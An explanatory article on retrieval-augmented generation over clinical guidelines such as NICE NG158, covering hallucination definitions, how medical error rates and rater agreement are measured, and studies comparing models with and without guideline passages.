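# Clinical guideline retrieval, hallucination in medical language models, and acceptable error rates

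## Guideline retrieval and medical hallucination explained

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it about medicine, so it can answer questions about diagnosis and treatment, often well. It can also describe, in equally fluent prose, a drug that does not exist or a dose that no authority recommends. Researchers call these outputs hallucinations.

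One common response is to connect the model to documents that doctors already trust, especially clinical guidelines, in which medical bodies review the evidence and give graded recommendations for diagnosis or treatment. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches the documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The same model without retrieved documents is called the base model.

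Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG before ChatGPT existed, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), to handle questions that require outside knowledge. An early medical version, Almanac, searched a curated set of guidelines and treatment recommendations, and clinicians compared its answers with those of standard chatbots. Almanac did better on six hand-scored measures, according to *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (2024). That result is now dated because developers have replaced the models involved, though the basic design is still in use.

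### What a guideline contains

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is the main publisher of guidelines in the United Kingdom. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025; not the Lewis cited earlier) built a RAG system on 300 NICE guidelines. These guidelines average 9,611 words each, but a doctor seeing a patient needs only a few lines.

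The few lines are usually a single numbered recommendation. For example, recommendation 1.6.1 of NG158, the NICE guideline on blood clots in the veins, covers catheter-directed thrombolysis, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the vein and release a drug that dissolves the clot. NICE advises doctors to consider this for people with a symptomatic clot in the iliofemoral vein, the large vein of the upper thigh and pelvis. Symptoms must have lasted less than 14 days, and the patient must have good functional status, a life expectancy of at least a year and a low risk of bleeding.

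Guidelines use specific words or codes to show how strong each recommendation is. NICE writes "offer" where it is confident that a treatment does more good than harm for most people, and "consider" where the balance is closer. The European Society of Cardiology gives each recommendation a class, from I (do this) through IIa and IIb (weaker) to III (do not), and a separate level of evidence, from A (several randomised trials) down to C (expert consensus or small studies). A class I recommendation can have only level C evidence, because experts sometimes strongly recommend something that nobody has tested in a trial. An answer that names the right drug but reports a class IIb recommendation as class I overstates how strongly the guideline recommends it.

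A recommendation also has numeric thresholds, here 14 days and one year, and a version. NICE marks some recommendations with the year it last changed them; one on thyroid testing ends with the tag "2023". These details don't settle what a particular patient should get. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) lists sound reasons for a clinician to depart from the standard path, including several illnesses at once, the patient's preferences and local constraints.

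### Why a trained model gives superseded advice

Guideline bodies revise their recommendations every few years, and the changes are often subtler than replacing one drug with another. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 revisions from 275 families of guidelines and sorted them into 12 kinds. The most common were additions, at 541. Another 152 revisions changed a dose or schedule, and 149 changed only the strength or certainty of the advice.

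Models give outdated advice only partly because new guidelines come out after their training ends. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) paired older and newer versions of guidelines from the same organisation and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions. Each offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5, a 2025 model, chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the outdated advice 15.1% of the time. Across the models they plotted, accuracy fell roughly linearly as guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the end of training.

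They suggest that the cause is how often a recommendation appears in the training text. Other writers cite and repeat an established recommendation for years, so the text holds many copies of it, while a recommendation from just before the training cut-off appears in only a few places. If that is right, a later cut-off would shift the problem to newer recommendations without removing it. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) reports a similar result from different material. When tested on 512 questions where the medical consensus had shifted, all eight models relied on outdated knowledge.

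Old advice is also hard to spot. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in cancer care, a model may back a superseded recommendation with evidence that was valid under the earlier standard. A doctor who looks up the trial behind such an answer will find a real trial, so checking the source may not reveal that the advice is out of date.

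A major reason to use RAG is that replacing a document in a searchable collection is quick and cheap, unlike retraining a large model whenever a guideline changes.

### One question, from search to answer

In a hypothetical case, a doctor types a question about a 58-year-old woman with iliofemoral deep vein thrombosis. The doctor writes that her leg has been swollen for ten days and that she is active with no known illnesses, then asks whether catheter-directed thrombolysis is an option. The doctor has not opened her hospital record, which includes an entry about a stomach ulcer that bled three weeks ago.

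Before anyone asks a question, software splits each guideline into chunks, short sections that the system can retrieve separately. Lewis and colleagues split the NICE guidelines at their headings and then divided any piece longer than 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), overlapping neighbouring pieces by 50 tokens so that a sentence at the boundary kept some context. They merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours. This process produced 10,195 chunks. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) describes a system for breast cancer team meetings that instead makes each recommendation its own chunk and stores its heading, identifier, source guideline and page with it. The choice of where to split the text matters clinically because a bad split could leave "consider thrombolysis" in one chunk and its four conditions in the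 next.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The best-performing embedding model in the NICE system uses 2,048 numbers per chunk. When the doctor's question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector **q**, and the system compares it with each chunk's vector **c** by cosine similarity:

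$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{c})=\frac{\sum_i q_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

Suppose each vector had two numbers instead of 2,048, with the question at (0.8, 0.6) and the thrombolysis chunk at (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.96. The cosine between the question and a chunk about hormone replacement at (−0.6, 0.8) is 0. All three vectors have length one, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 and only the sum on top needs computing. The NICE system scales its vectors to length one for this reason.

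A high similarity score means that two texts share a topic, but the recommendation may still not apply to the patient. Lewis and colleagues illustrate good matching with a question about a patient who has had symptoms for a month, and they give it a similarity of 0.95 with recommendation 1.6.1. That recommendation has a 14-day limit, which excludes the patient.

Embeddings can blur rare technical words, so many systems run a keyword search alongside. The usual method is BM25, which scores a chunk *D* against the words *q₁* … *qₙ* of the question:

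$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{f(q_i,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, |*D*| is the chunk's length and avgdl the average length. The constant *k₁* limits how much repetition can add, and *b* sets how strongly the formula penalises long chunks. IDF measures rarity:

$$\text{IDF}(q_i)=\ln\frac{N+1}{n(q_i)+0.5}$$

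The collection holds *N* chunks, and *n(qᵢ)* of them contain the word *qᵢ*. If "thrombolysis" occurred in 10 of the 10,195 chunks, its weight would be about 6.9, while a word found in 5,000 of them would get about 0.7.

The system now has two ranked lists, and their scores are on different scales. Reciprocal-rank fusion gets round this by ignoring the scores and using only the positions:

$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{m}\frac{w_m}{k+\text{rank}_m(d)}$$

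The sum runs over the search methods *m*, each with a weight *w*. Setting every weight to 1 gives the unweighted form. The constant *k*, often 60, limits the influence of a single first-place ranking. Suppose recommendation 1.6.1 ranks third by embedding and first by keyword, while a chunk on blood-thinning drugs ranks first by embedding and sixth by keyword. With *k* at 60 and equal weights, 1.6.1 scores 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.0323 and the other chunk scores 1/61 + 1/66 = 0.0315, so 1.6.1 ranks first.

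The next step is reranking. The embedding model processed the question and chunk separately, whereas a reranker takes them together as a single input and estimates whether the chunk answers the question, so "ten days" and "less than 14 days" can jointly affect the score. Reranking the whole collection takes too much computation, and Lewis and colleagues rerank only the top 15 chunks.

Their figures give some idea of what each stage contributes to recall@k, the share of needed reference passages that appear among the first *k* retrieved.

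| Search method | Recall@1 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 48.2% | 88.7% |
| Embeddings | 71.8% | 98.5% |
| Both, merged | 69.9% | 98.9% |
| Both, merged and reranked | 81.0% | 99.1% |

Merging made the first result slightly worse and the top ten slightly better, while reranking brought a larger gain. *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) also reports a gain of only fractions of a point from merging two embedding models. The recall figures probably overstate performance in real use, because a doctor in a hurry types vaguer questions than the 7,901 in the test, each of which a language model wrote from the chunk that the search then had to find.

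The system then inserts the selected chunks into the prompt, the text that the model receives. The NICE system inserts ten chunks and instructs the model to use only the supplied context, to invent no links, and to reply that no relevant guidelines were found if nothing fits. However, Li and Zhu found that retrieval slightly lowered most models' scores on one set of examination questions, and they suspect that irrelevant documents were the cause.

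For the woman with the clot, the model might now answer that thrombolysis is an option, because NICE advises considering it for iliofemoral thrombosis when symptoms have lasted less than 14 days and the patient has good functional status, a life expectancy of a year or more and a low bleeding risk. It would cite NG158, recommendation 1.6.1, with a link the doctor could open to check the answer.

### Checking afterwards, and quoting verbatim

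Retrieval can also happen after the model has answered, whether or not it had documents to work from. Software splits the answer into individually checkable claims and searches for passages relevant to each. A second model, the verifier, then marks each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. If the answer had put the limit at 28 days, the search should bring up recommendation 1.6.1 and the verifier should mark the claim as refuted. Because the verifier checks one claim at a time, it is less able to notice what the answer left out.

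A stricter design generates no new text. Ive and colleagues built a chatbot for the guidelines of University College London Hospitals that, as Lewis and colleagues describe it, could only extract and display the guidelines' own sentences. It missed no critical information in a test, but the test covered only six small documents. Such a system cannot misquote a threshold, but it can still show the wrong passage, and it leaves the doctor to apply the text without help.

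### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use several words for what can go wrong, and the words are not interchangeable. The examples below all concern the same woman.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A false or unsupported statement by a model | "NICE advises thrombolysis up to 28 days after symptoms begin" |
| Faithfulness | Agreement with the retrieved text, whether or not that text is right for the patient | "Symptoms must have lasted less than 14 days", with recommendation 1.6.1 in the prompt |
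| Factuality | Agreement with accepted medical knowledge | "Blood-thinning drugs are the usual treatment for deep vein thrombosis", which is true whatever the system retrieved |
| Omission | Failure to mention something the patient needed | An answer that gives the 14-day limit and leaves out bleeding risk |
| Commission | Recommendation of something inappropriate | Advice to go ahead with thrombolysis three weeks after a bleeding ulcer |

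Because the definition of hallucination covers statements that are false or unsupported, studies can disagree about what to count. Suppose the model makes a true statement about blood-thinning drugs, which none of the ten chunks mentions. A study that counts unsupported statements would classify this as a hallucination, but a study that counts only false statements would not. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not contain and may or may not be wrong.

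*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* defines hallucination more broadly, with seven categories that include outdated facts, neglect of the supplied context and unsafe recommendations. Under this definition, a superseded dose is a hallucination even if the model reproduces the old guideline perfectly. Studies that use different definitions can therefore report very different hallucination rates for the same set of answers.

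RAG most directly improves faithfulness, but an entirely faithful answer can still be wrong for the patient. The answer to the doctor's question reproduces recommendation 1.6.1 correctly, with all four conditions, but its "yes" is bad advice for a woman whose ulcer bled three weeks ago. The bleed was in her record and not in any guideline. The source text may also be wrong. If the hospital's collection still held an old protocol with a 28-day limit, an answer that repeated the outdated limit would still be faithful to the protocol. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their own system will pass on any error in a NICE guideline to the user.

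They put 70 questions to two models supplied with NICE passages and had a language model rate the answers for faithfulness. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% and its GPT-4.1 scored 99.3%. Seven clinicians then reviewed answers to the same questions and, on average, marked three of o4-mini's and one of GPT-4.1's as unsafe, so the model with the slightly higher faithfulness score gave more unsafe answers. The main cause was omission, such as an answer that gave only some of the criteria for cancer screening. A faithfulness score covers only the claims an answer makes, so it does not reflect important information the answer leaves out.

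### Errors that remain when the text is there

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Yubin Kim et al., 2025) defines a medical hallucination as model output that is factually wrong, contradicts itself or lacks authoritative clinical evidence, in a way that could change a clinical decision. Under this definition, reasoning from correct facts to the wrong treatment would count as a hallucination, but giving the wrong date for the discovery of penicillin would not.

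They then looked at why models fail by testing 11 of them and having physicians audit the hallucinations that remained. Between 64% and 72% came from failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. This matters for RAG because retrieval supplies knowledge, such as the 14-day limit, but the model still has to work out from a long set of notes when the swelling began, and to connect an ulcer in one paragraph with a bleeding risk in another.

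The exact share is less certain than the general point. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, advises caution because the figure comes from one study and one dataset. The choice of task probably matters too. In the physician annotation that Kim and colleagues describe, models used 20 published case records to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and list possible diagnoses. The case record in such tasks already contains many of the facts, so gaps in a model's knowledge are less likely to show. Questions about this year's recommended dose would presumably produce a different mix of errors.

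Zeng and colleagues tested more directly what happens when the right text is in the prompt. They gave 14 models an earlier recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, and had GPT-5 grade the responses. With the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 98.0% of responses reflected that the advice had changed and 91.6% were clinically correct, but only 77.9% included the whole revision. Common faults in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, included dropped qualifiers, the wrong strength of recommendation and the wrong patient population. Telling that model to prioritize the revised evidence cut the share of responses that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share that included the whole revision stayed almost unchanged, at about 59%.

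The setting was harder than ordinary RAG in one respect, because the prompt always contained the old recommendation next to the new evidence. A collection that still contains old versions would create the same situation. Full incorporation is also a strict standard, and a response can fall short of it without endangering anyone. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the responses, a sample deliberately weighted towards difficult cases, and found that 144 had not fully incorporated the revision. Of those 144, 61 were clinically wrong.

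## How error rates in medical answers are counted

A "2% error rate" means little unless its denominator is stated. The denominator can be individual claims, whole answers, clinical cases or patients, and the same model gets a very different rate for each.

The thrombolysis answer in the earlier example makes seven checkable claims: that NICE advises considering the treatment, that the advice concerns iliofemoral clots, that each of four conditions applies, and that all this comes from recommendation 1.6.1. Write *p* for the chance that any one claim is wrong and *n* for the number of claims. Each claim is right with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them are right with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

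$$P(\text{at least one error})=1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 2% and *n* at 7, about 13% of answers contain an error. The table below applies the same formula to larger units, assuming that a doctor asks three such questions about each case and that a patient has two cases in a year.

| Unit | Size | Share with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | – | 2% |
| Answer | 7 claims | 13% |
| Case | 3 answers | 35% |
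| Patient | 2 cases | 57% |

A developer who wants only 2% of seven-claim answers to contain an error has to get the error rate per claim down to about 0.3%.

The multiplication assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim makes a second neither more nor less likely. That is doubtful, since an answer built on the wrong passage will often be wrong in several places. Without the assumption, a 2% error rate per claim in answers of seven claims could mean that anywhere from 2% of answers contain an error (if all seven claims are always wrong together) to 14% (if no answer ever contains two errors).

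Errors in real answers do not seem to be independent. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the sources that models cite support their statements. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement. In the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), a doctor checked 330 statements from 72 responses, or about 4.6 per response. If errors were independent, about 81% of responses of that length would contain at least one unsupported statement. The observed share is probably lower because unsupported statements cluster in some responses, although GPT-4o's answers may differ in length from those in the sample, and a mix of very short and very long answers would also lower the share.

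All of these units count a wrong page number and a tenfold overdose equally, which is why some benchmarks weight errors by severity.

### Who decides what is an error

When a model takes a multiple-choice examination, an answer that differs from the answer key counts as an error. Scoring this way is easy and consistent, but the model only has to recognise the right answer in a list of options, which a doctor's question doesn't provide. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, cite earlier work by Singh and colleagues in which medical models' performance fell by 39% when questions changed from multiple choice to open answers.

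Open-ended answers can be checked against their source text. Wu and colleagues pass a statement if at least one cited page supports it, which tests faithfulness to the source rather than factual accuracy.

Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians rate five models' answers to questions from German medical flashcards. The physicians marked an answer incorrect if it contained a factual error, left out something necessary or was too vague to assess. An answer marked incorrect could therefore be a hallucination, an omission or just too vague.

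Because physicians' time is expensive, many studies use an automated judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. This works fairly well on narrow questions. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 only whether a given page supported a given statement, and it agreed with the majority of three doctors on 88% of 284 statement-page pairs.

Broader judgements are harder to automate. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five automated judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models as judges on five clinical tasks. On some tasks, the best judge agreed with physicians as often as physicians agreed with each other, but no single model did so on all five. On one set of landmark diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians 68% of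 the time, compared with only 28–30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5. The choice of judge could therefore greatly change the error rate reported for the same answers. Hallucination rates also changed with the scoring method in one of the experiments comparing models with and without guidelines.

Philipp and colleagues measured two further weaknesses of automated judges. Four of the five models rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Seven of the nine automated judges also almost never declined to judge, abstaining on about 0.5% of answers or less overall. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest.

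### Agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement between two doctors is the percentage of answers on which their ratings match. This percentage looks too good when errors are rare. Suppose two doctors each rate the same 100 answers, and each marks 90 right and 10 wrong. They match on 86 right answers and 6 wrong ones, which gives 92% agreement. However, if they had handed out the same numbers of marks at random, they would still have matched on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

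$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.92-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.56$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". The lower figure describes these two doctors fairly, because they agreed on only six of the 14 answers that at least one of them marked as wrong.

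The same effect appears in the German study. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of ratings for Gemma 3 4B and 82.9% for the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was lower for the smaller model (0.618 against 0.656), because it was wrong so often that raters would have agreed on most of its answers by chance.

Kappa compares two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings and can treat some disagreements as worse than others:

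$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*Dₒ* is the observed disagreement and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected by chance. The ten physicians had a mean alpha of 0.598 on whether answers were correct, close to their mean kappa of 0.612. Alpha was only 0.208 on whether questions were easy, medium or hard, with an easy–hard disagreement counting four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

Disagreement among experts limits how small an error rate a study can measure. In HealthBench, a large dataset for evaluating medical AI, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). Philipp and colleagues brought in an extra physician to settle disputes and still had no majority for 374 of 19,000 answers (2.0%), which they excluded. A model with a measured error rate of 2% on this material would have about as many undecided answers as wrong ones.

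Raters can agree closely and still be biased, so it matters that they are blinded, meaning that they don't know which system wrote each answer. A rater who expects guidelines to help may read an answer more charitably after learning that the model had them, and a rater who works for the developer has another reason to be generous. If all the raters expect guidelines to help, kappa will be high despite the bias. Blinding is difficult in studies of RAG because a citation to NG158 reveals which answer came with documents, unless the researchers remove the citations or give both systems the same format.

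### When a test finds no errors

The most dangerous errors are usually rare, and a test may find none at all. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to fellow surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. They credited it to Hanley and advised using it for more than 30 cases.

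*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (2026) reviews 11 studies, only two of which quantified hallucination or error rates. One of these, by Aguirre and colleagues, found no fabricated responses to 60 caregiver queries. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the fabrication rate is about 3/60, or 5%. A model that fabricated something in one answer out of 50 would have had about a 30% chance of producing no fabrications in 60 answers.

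To show that an error rate is below 0.1%, a study needs about 3,000 cases without an error. If it finds one error, it needs about 4,700 cases. The cases also have to be separate, because 3,000 rewordings of 100 questions provide much less evidence than 3,000 different questions.

The bound also depends on how thoroughly the raters check for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection was whenever a study reports zero events. If raters catch only half of the errors, they would need to find none in 6,000 cases to support the same 0.1% bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups. If only 60 of 3,000 error-free cases involved pregnant women, the bound for pregnant women would be 5%.

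The 3/*n* figure is a deliberately pessimistic upper bound, not an estimate of the true rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such probabilities. Multiplying the upper bound for wrong answers by the upper bound for doctors missing them would probably overstate the risk considerably.

### Test cases and real use

A low error rate on test cases applies to practice only if the cases resemble those the system will be used on. Philipp and colleagues deliberately made their test hard: for 80% of the questions, no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.2% on those questions and 92.5% on the rest, or 66.0% overall. If the hard questions had made up only 20% of the test, it would have scored about 86%.

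Some researchers write questions to provoke mistakes. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports on an audit of five chatbots published in *BMJ Open*. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) points out that a five-chatbot audit, apparently the same one, used adversarial prompts, so its result is weak evidence about routine use.

Tests can also be too easy, because they often supply information that a real user would not have or think to mention. ScienceAlert describes a test of 21 models in *JAMA Network Open*. The models failed to suggest the right set of possible conditions more than 80% of the time when given only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms. Their accuracy rose above 90% with examination findings and laboratory results. In another study described in the same article, chatbots alone got the right answer almost 95% of the time,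 but people using them got it less than 35% of the time.

### An example: errors in consultation notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed error counts for a different task, turning consultation transcripts into clinical notes. The researchers ran 18 experiments, each with 25 mock primary care consultations from a public dataset. Most of the experiments used GPT-4, with different prompts and workflows.

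The team recruited 50 doctors and assigned two to review each of the 450 notes. The doctors labelled a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They labelled a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. An error was major if it could change diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

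| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences counted | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The hallucination rate of 1.47% and the omission rate of 3.45% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of the sentences in the notes and the second is a share of the sentences in the consultations. Much of what people say in a consultation does not belong in a note, so the notes must have lost more than 3.45% of the relevant sentences. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but there were so many more omissions that the notes contained over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. If errors were independent, a hallucination rate of 1.47% per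 sentence would mean that about 35% of notes contained a hallucination, since a note has about 29 sentences.

Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations, and negations, in which the note contradicted a clinically relevant fact, made up 30%. The rest mixed up topics or gave a cause that nobody had stated. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that lists the next steps for colleagues and patients.

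The team then graded the risk of major errors by combining likelihood with consequence, as makers of medical devices do. Consequence had five levels, from a minor injury with quick recovery in one patient to the death or permanent incapacity of several. Likelihood also had five levels. The lowest, "very low", was described as a negligible or nearly negligible possibility and covered errors that occurred less than 1% of the time, but a clinic that produced 1,000 notes a week could still see several such errors every week.

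Changing the prompts had large effects in both directions. Each figure below is the total for 25 notes.

| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised template and stricter style rules (experiment 3 to 8) | 4 to 1 (major only) | 24 to 10 | 114 to 74 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note (3 to 5) | 9 to 54 | 24 to 47 | 114 to 188 |
| Style and heading rules for notes in a structured data format (6 to 11) | 4 to 3 | 61 to 0 | 130 to 54 |

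The style rules included instructions to keep important negative findings such as "no fever", preserve quantities and record whether the patient had drug allergies. Extracting facts first made every kind of error more common. That experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, so the overall rate of 1.47% is an average across good and bad designs rather than the rate for any single system.

Most of the changes in omissions are too large to be due to chance. The hallucination counts are much weaker evidence of improvement. If two prompts were equally prone to major hallucinations and produced five between them, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur more than a third of the time. Finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% of notes. The team also compared prompts on the same consultations it used to refine them, which tends to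 make the final version look better than it is.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product supplied the baseline prompts, and two of them reviewed the annotations and scored the safety impact. The main text gives no kappa or alpha and does not mention blinding. Its claim that the best results were better than human error rates relies on another study's count of errors in human notes. In the team's own test, notes written by clinicians contained slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's.

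Even a reliable error rate for notes would not apply to medical advice. A transcript contains nearly everything that belongs in the note, so a rater can check each sentence against it, and the doctor who was present can catch mistakes. A model giving advice has to find the right guideline, determine whether it applies to this patient and identify what the question left out. Even within summarisation, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist, cites error rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

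### How studies of medical RAG measure errors

*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 157 studies of RAG in health care that appeared between January 2024 and May 2026. It records what each study measured and how.

| What the study reported | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| A test with intended users, in live care or after deployment | 17 of 157 |
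| A separate score for retrieval | 47 of 157 |
| A check of answers against the retrieved evidence | 41 of 157 |
| A formal measure of safety | 45 of 157 |
| Agreement between raters, where people rated answers | 26 of 94 |
| Safeguards against bias, where a model judged answers | 15 of 41 |

Only two studies were prospective clinical studies, and three covered real-world deployment or monitoring afterwards. These counts include only what the studies reported, so some researchers may have run checks they did not describe. The reviewers did not grade the studies' quality.

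Most studies scored only the final answer, which makes their results hard to interpret. If a RAG system gives better answers than the base model, the improvement may come from the retrieved passages, a more careful prompt, or a different answer format. If it gives worse answers, the search may have missed the right passage or the model may have used it incorrectly. Scoring retrieval separately helps distinguish these explanations.

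Of the studies that checked answers against evidence, 20 checked whole answers, 17 checked claims or statements and 21 checked citations or sources, with some doing more than one. As the formula for *n* claims shows, the same output can have very different error rates depending on which unit is counted. Zhao and colleagues also found that scoring guides for "hallucination" vary widely and may mix unsupported statements, factual errors, omissions and misplaced certainty. Averaging the published rates would therefore combine measurements of different things.

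Safety measures varied as much. Of the 45 studies that measured safety, 22 used general ratings of safety or harm, and 10 looked at specific clinical consequences, such as a drug the patient should not take or a failure to recognise an urgent case. Another six measured safety by hallucination, factual accuracy or mismatch with the evidence, although these measures can miss omissions.

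## Experiments comparing the same model with and without guidelines

Researchers can measure what guidelines add by asking one model the same questions with and without guideline passages in the prompt. This keeps the model's general ability constant. Many published comparisons instead compare a RAG system built on one model with base models from other companies, so any difference could come from either the model or the guidelines.

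Lewis and colleagues cite two early studies, both from 2024, that found large gains. Kresevic and colleagues raised accuracy on a hepatitis C guideline from 43% to 99% with a customised system, and Ferber and colleagues raised the share of correct answers about cancer guidelines from 57% to 84%. Both studies used models that are now outdated, and later experiments have mostly found smaller gains.

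### Five models and an oral cancer guideline

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) used the 156-page German guideline on oral cavity cancer from 2021. With a small group of specialists, they wrote 50 questions on topics from risk factors to follow-up. Twenty-two asked for facts, 17 asked how strongly the guideline recommends something, six asked for a clinical decision and five described a patient. Two reviewers took the reference answer to each question from the guideline.

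The team tested GPT-5 and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The search worked much like the NICE system's, but added five passages to the prompt instead of ten. The models received the same instructions with and without the guideline.

An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was given each question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but was not told which model wrote the answer or whether that model had the guideline. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged a hallucination if the answer contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or included made-up details.

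| Model | Accuracy without → with guideline | Gain (95% confidence interval) | Answers with a hallucination, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.18 → 4.48 | 0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% → 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 → 4.44 | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 → 4.34 | 0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% → 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 → 4.38 | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% → 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 → 4.34 | 0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% → 4% |
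| All five | – | 0.64 (0.47 to 0.80) | 42% → 4% |

Each model answered 50 questions per condition, so the bottom row corresponds to 106 flagged answers out of 250 without the guideline and 10 out of 250 with it. The flag does not distinguish serious errors from minor ones. Every model was prompted to give recommendation grades where possible, and a model without the guideline had to recall or guess them, so some of the 106 answers probably named the right treatment but the wrong grade.

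Accuracy rose most in the three weaker models. The gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek were small enough to be due to chance. The scale may partly explain this, since GPT-5 started at 4.18 out of 5 and could have gained at most 0.82 points. Hallucinations, however, fell steeply in all five models.

The team then added 25 questions based on the same guideline's recommendations. Accuracy rose by 1.11 points on average, and the hallucination rate fell from 32% to 1%. On these questions DeepSeek and Mistral Small each gained 1.24 points, and GPT-5 gained a statistically significant 0.64. A strong model can evidently gain a lot from a guideline when it does not already know the answers. On 20 questions about a second German guideline, which covers jaw damage linked to drugs that slow bone loss, accuracy rose by 1.07 points and the hallucination rate fell from 40% to 4%. Both guidelines come from the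 same specialty, so this result is only weak evidence about the rest of medicine.

In another test, Vollmer and colleagues skipped the search and gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline. Its accuracy reached 4.96, compared with 4.44 when it depended on the search, and the judge flagged no hallucinations. (With 50 answers, the 3/*n* rule still allows a true rate of about 6%.)

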